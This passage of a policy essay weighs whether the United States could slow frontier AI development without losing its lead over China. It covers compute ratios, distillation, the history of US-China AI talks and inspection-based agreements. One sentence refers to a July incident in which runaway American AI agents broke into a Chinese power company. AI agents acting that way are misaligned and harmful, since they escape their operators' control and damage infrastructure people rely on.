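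IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, and if four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25 months. If American companies gave up a fifth of their computing power, they would lose about one month of their lead. If they gave up half, the advantage would fall to eightfold and the lead before distillation to 9.75 months. Distillation would then reduce the lead to about 4.9 months if it still erased half, or to 3.25 months if it still erased a full 6.5 months.

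ChinaTalk concludes that America may not need to wait for an agreement with China before regulating its companies. The newsletter post *America First* similarly argues that American labs could together slow frontier AI development and still keep their lead, though its author calls this speculation.

A long, one-sided halt would still endanger the American lead. If American labs stopped training new models, Chinese companies could catch up in about seven months. They would then slow down, with nobody left to follow, but they would be ahead. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, which is much longer than seven months, and this helps explain why he also wants chip controls and an eventual agreement. Few people propose that the United States stop alone. Even the campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for an international pause enforced by a treaty, according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose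 The Race With China*.

Chinese officials rejected American calls for pacing in September, and nothing suggests that they would copy an American slowdown out of goodwill. But if these estimates are right that much of China's speed comes from following American companies, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, whether its government wanted that or not.

### How these estimates could be wrong

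A smaller lead would give the United States less room to slow down. According to Zuhair's *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months*, Sacks himself has said that Chinese models are only three to six months behind, and has used this to argue against overregulation. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models launched in early 2026 within a few per cent of the American leaders. If the lead is three months, giving up half of America's computing power could erase most of it. But the same article questions whether being first matters as much as people think. In 2025 the most popular model among users of one coding tool changed nearly every month, and no lab stayed on top.

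Chinese companies might also use their computing power more efficiently. Shortages give them a reason to look for ways to do so, and they have found some well-known ones. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with fewer chips to discover better methods faster. Labs with more chips can run more experiments. American companies also learn from Chinese discoveries once they are public.

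That answers the claim that China will be the better inventor, but not a weaker version of it. During an American slowdown, Chinese engineers would keep finding their own efficiency gains, while American labs with less computing power would run fewer experiments. Chinese companies would have fewer American discoveries to rely on, but the American advantage in making discoveries would also shrink.

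More chips would help China more directly. By the same rough rule, each doubling of Chinese computing power relative to American cuts about three months from the lead that computing power gives the United States. Brookings expects Beijing to redouble its efforts to make all its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If he is right, the American advantage will last for some time. It may also grow, because IFP's 16-fold estimate counted computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

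A bigger danger to America's lead is that China could pool the computing power it already has. IFP compares leading companies, but China's computing power is spread across many companies. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project imagines a single Chinese national effort with 10% of the world's computing power, two-thirds of China's share, against 15–20% for the leading American company. America would still have an advantage, but at most a twofold one. By the rule above, that would give it a lead of two or three months before accounting for distillation, compared with 13 months for a 16-fold advantage.

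How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on whether China is racing. If Beijing keeps leaving AI to competing companies, the United States can slow down a little. But if China decided to race in earnest, it could pool most of its computing power, and the United States might lose its lead with the same slowdown. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of such a project in 2025. A US government that slowed down would therefore want to watch for Chinese projects merging, which would be hard to hide at that scale.

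American labs may also succeed in stopping distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If this lasts, the American lead will grow even without a slowdown, giving the United States more time to work on safety before China catches up. Holding models back would then do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would be learning less from them anyway.

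It may not last. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also doesn't hide its actions. When an agent edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can record every step.

### What the two governments have promised each other

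If the United States can't sustain a long slowdown alone, it would need an agreement with China, and the compliance claim is that China would break one. The two governments have been talking about AI since 2024, with a long gap. That short record so far contains more evidence of delay than of cheating.

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The agreement included no inspections, so neither government can tell whether the other is keeping it. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for about two years.

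Both governments have made cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The US government also put the Beijing Academy of AI, a founding member of China's counterpart to those institutes, on a trade blacklist. Americans worry about the precedent China set in August 2022, when it suspended the hotline between the two armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

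Trump's visit to China in May 2026 ended the freeze, and the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent wanted the dialogue to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a "race to the top" on safety. In July, former American officials argued that talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that argument would have had a reason to say as little as possible in the talks.

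Chinese scholars were interested in cooperation but wary of it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted China and the United States to exchange safety incident reports and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that America had written alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic". She proposed narrow steps, including ways to report AI incidents, because one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

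Bessent had said talks could start within four to eight weeks, a timetable Beijing never confirmed. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported an exchange on AI in September, about four months after the visit, as part of wider trade consultations. That was slow, but the Board of Trade that the governments set up after the same summit took even longer to hold its first meeting, on 13 November.

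Later in September, Xi went to Washington, and the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments' published accounts differed little, except that the White House used "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed on the new term. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

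The channel would be useful after something like the July attack. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered it. But somebody would have to answer, and Beijing would have to believe the message. In mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also hadn't published a definition of an incident.

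Bessent spoke that month as if the channel were still being set up. He expected the two countries to share testing methods and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for November, but in early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place or whether the channel had opened.

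Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, Washington had announced its new chip restrictions, which two Chinese ministries opposed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the curbs among the threats to the recent thaw. Xi still told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese leaders evidently did not make AI talks conditional on chips, at least on that occasion, although critics of such talks had expected them to.

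Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Neither government has clearly broken a promise about AI, but neither has made one that the other could verify, so the record can't settle the compliance claim. The old military hotline is better evidence for the sceptics than anything in the AI talks, because Beijing cut it off during a crisis, when the two countries would most need a channel for AI incidents. But Beijing also agreed to revive talks with the United States and kept them going through a dispute over chips, which counts against the claim that talks with China are pointless.

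### Agreements that inspectors can check

The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections. With good inspections, a government needs to know less about what its rival believes, because it can rely on the rival's fear of getting caught.

In the earlier example of two states under moderate danger, each can expect 57 if both are careful, and a state that secretly races against a careful rival can expect 80. Suppose that inspectors might catch the cheating early enough for the other state to race as well, which would leave each with 36. A state would then expect less from cheating than from being careful if the chance of getting caught were above about 52%, so the inspectors don't have to be perfect.

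A rival that sees no danger in AI is harder to deter. It expects 60 points whether both sides are careful or both race, and 100 if it wins. It loses nothing if inspectors catch it cheating, so it has reason to try to win. The agreement would therefore need a penalty that hurts a government whatever it believes about AI risk, such as the loss of imported chips. If the penalty took away 40 points, the rival would do better to keep the agreement as long as the chance of getting caught was above 50%. China would need the same protection against an American president who calls the danger a hoax.

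Either country might refuse to let inspectors in. Trump says America opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Cai's objection to American-made rules suggests that Chinese officials would resist too. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Inspectors can look for large data centres full of advanced chips, but Rendall and colleagues also warn that, as methods improve, developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on watching data centres would then stop working, even if both governments had kept it until that point.
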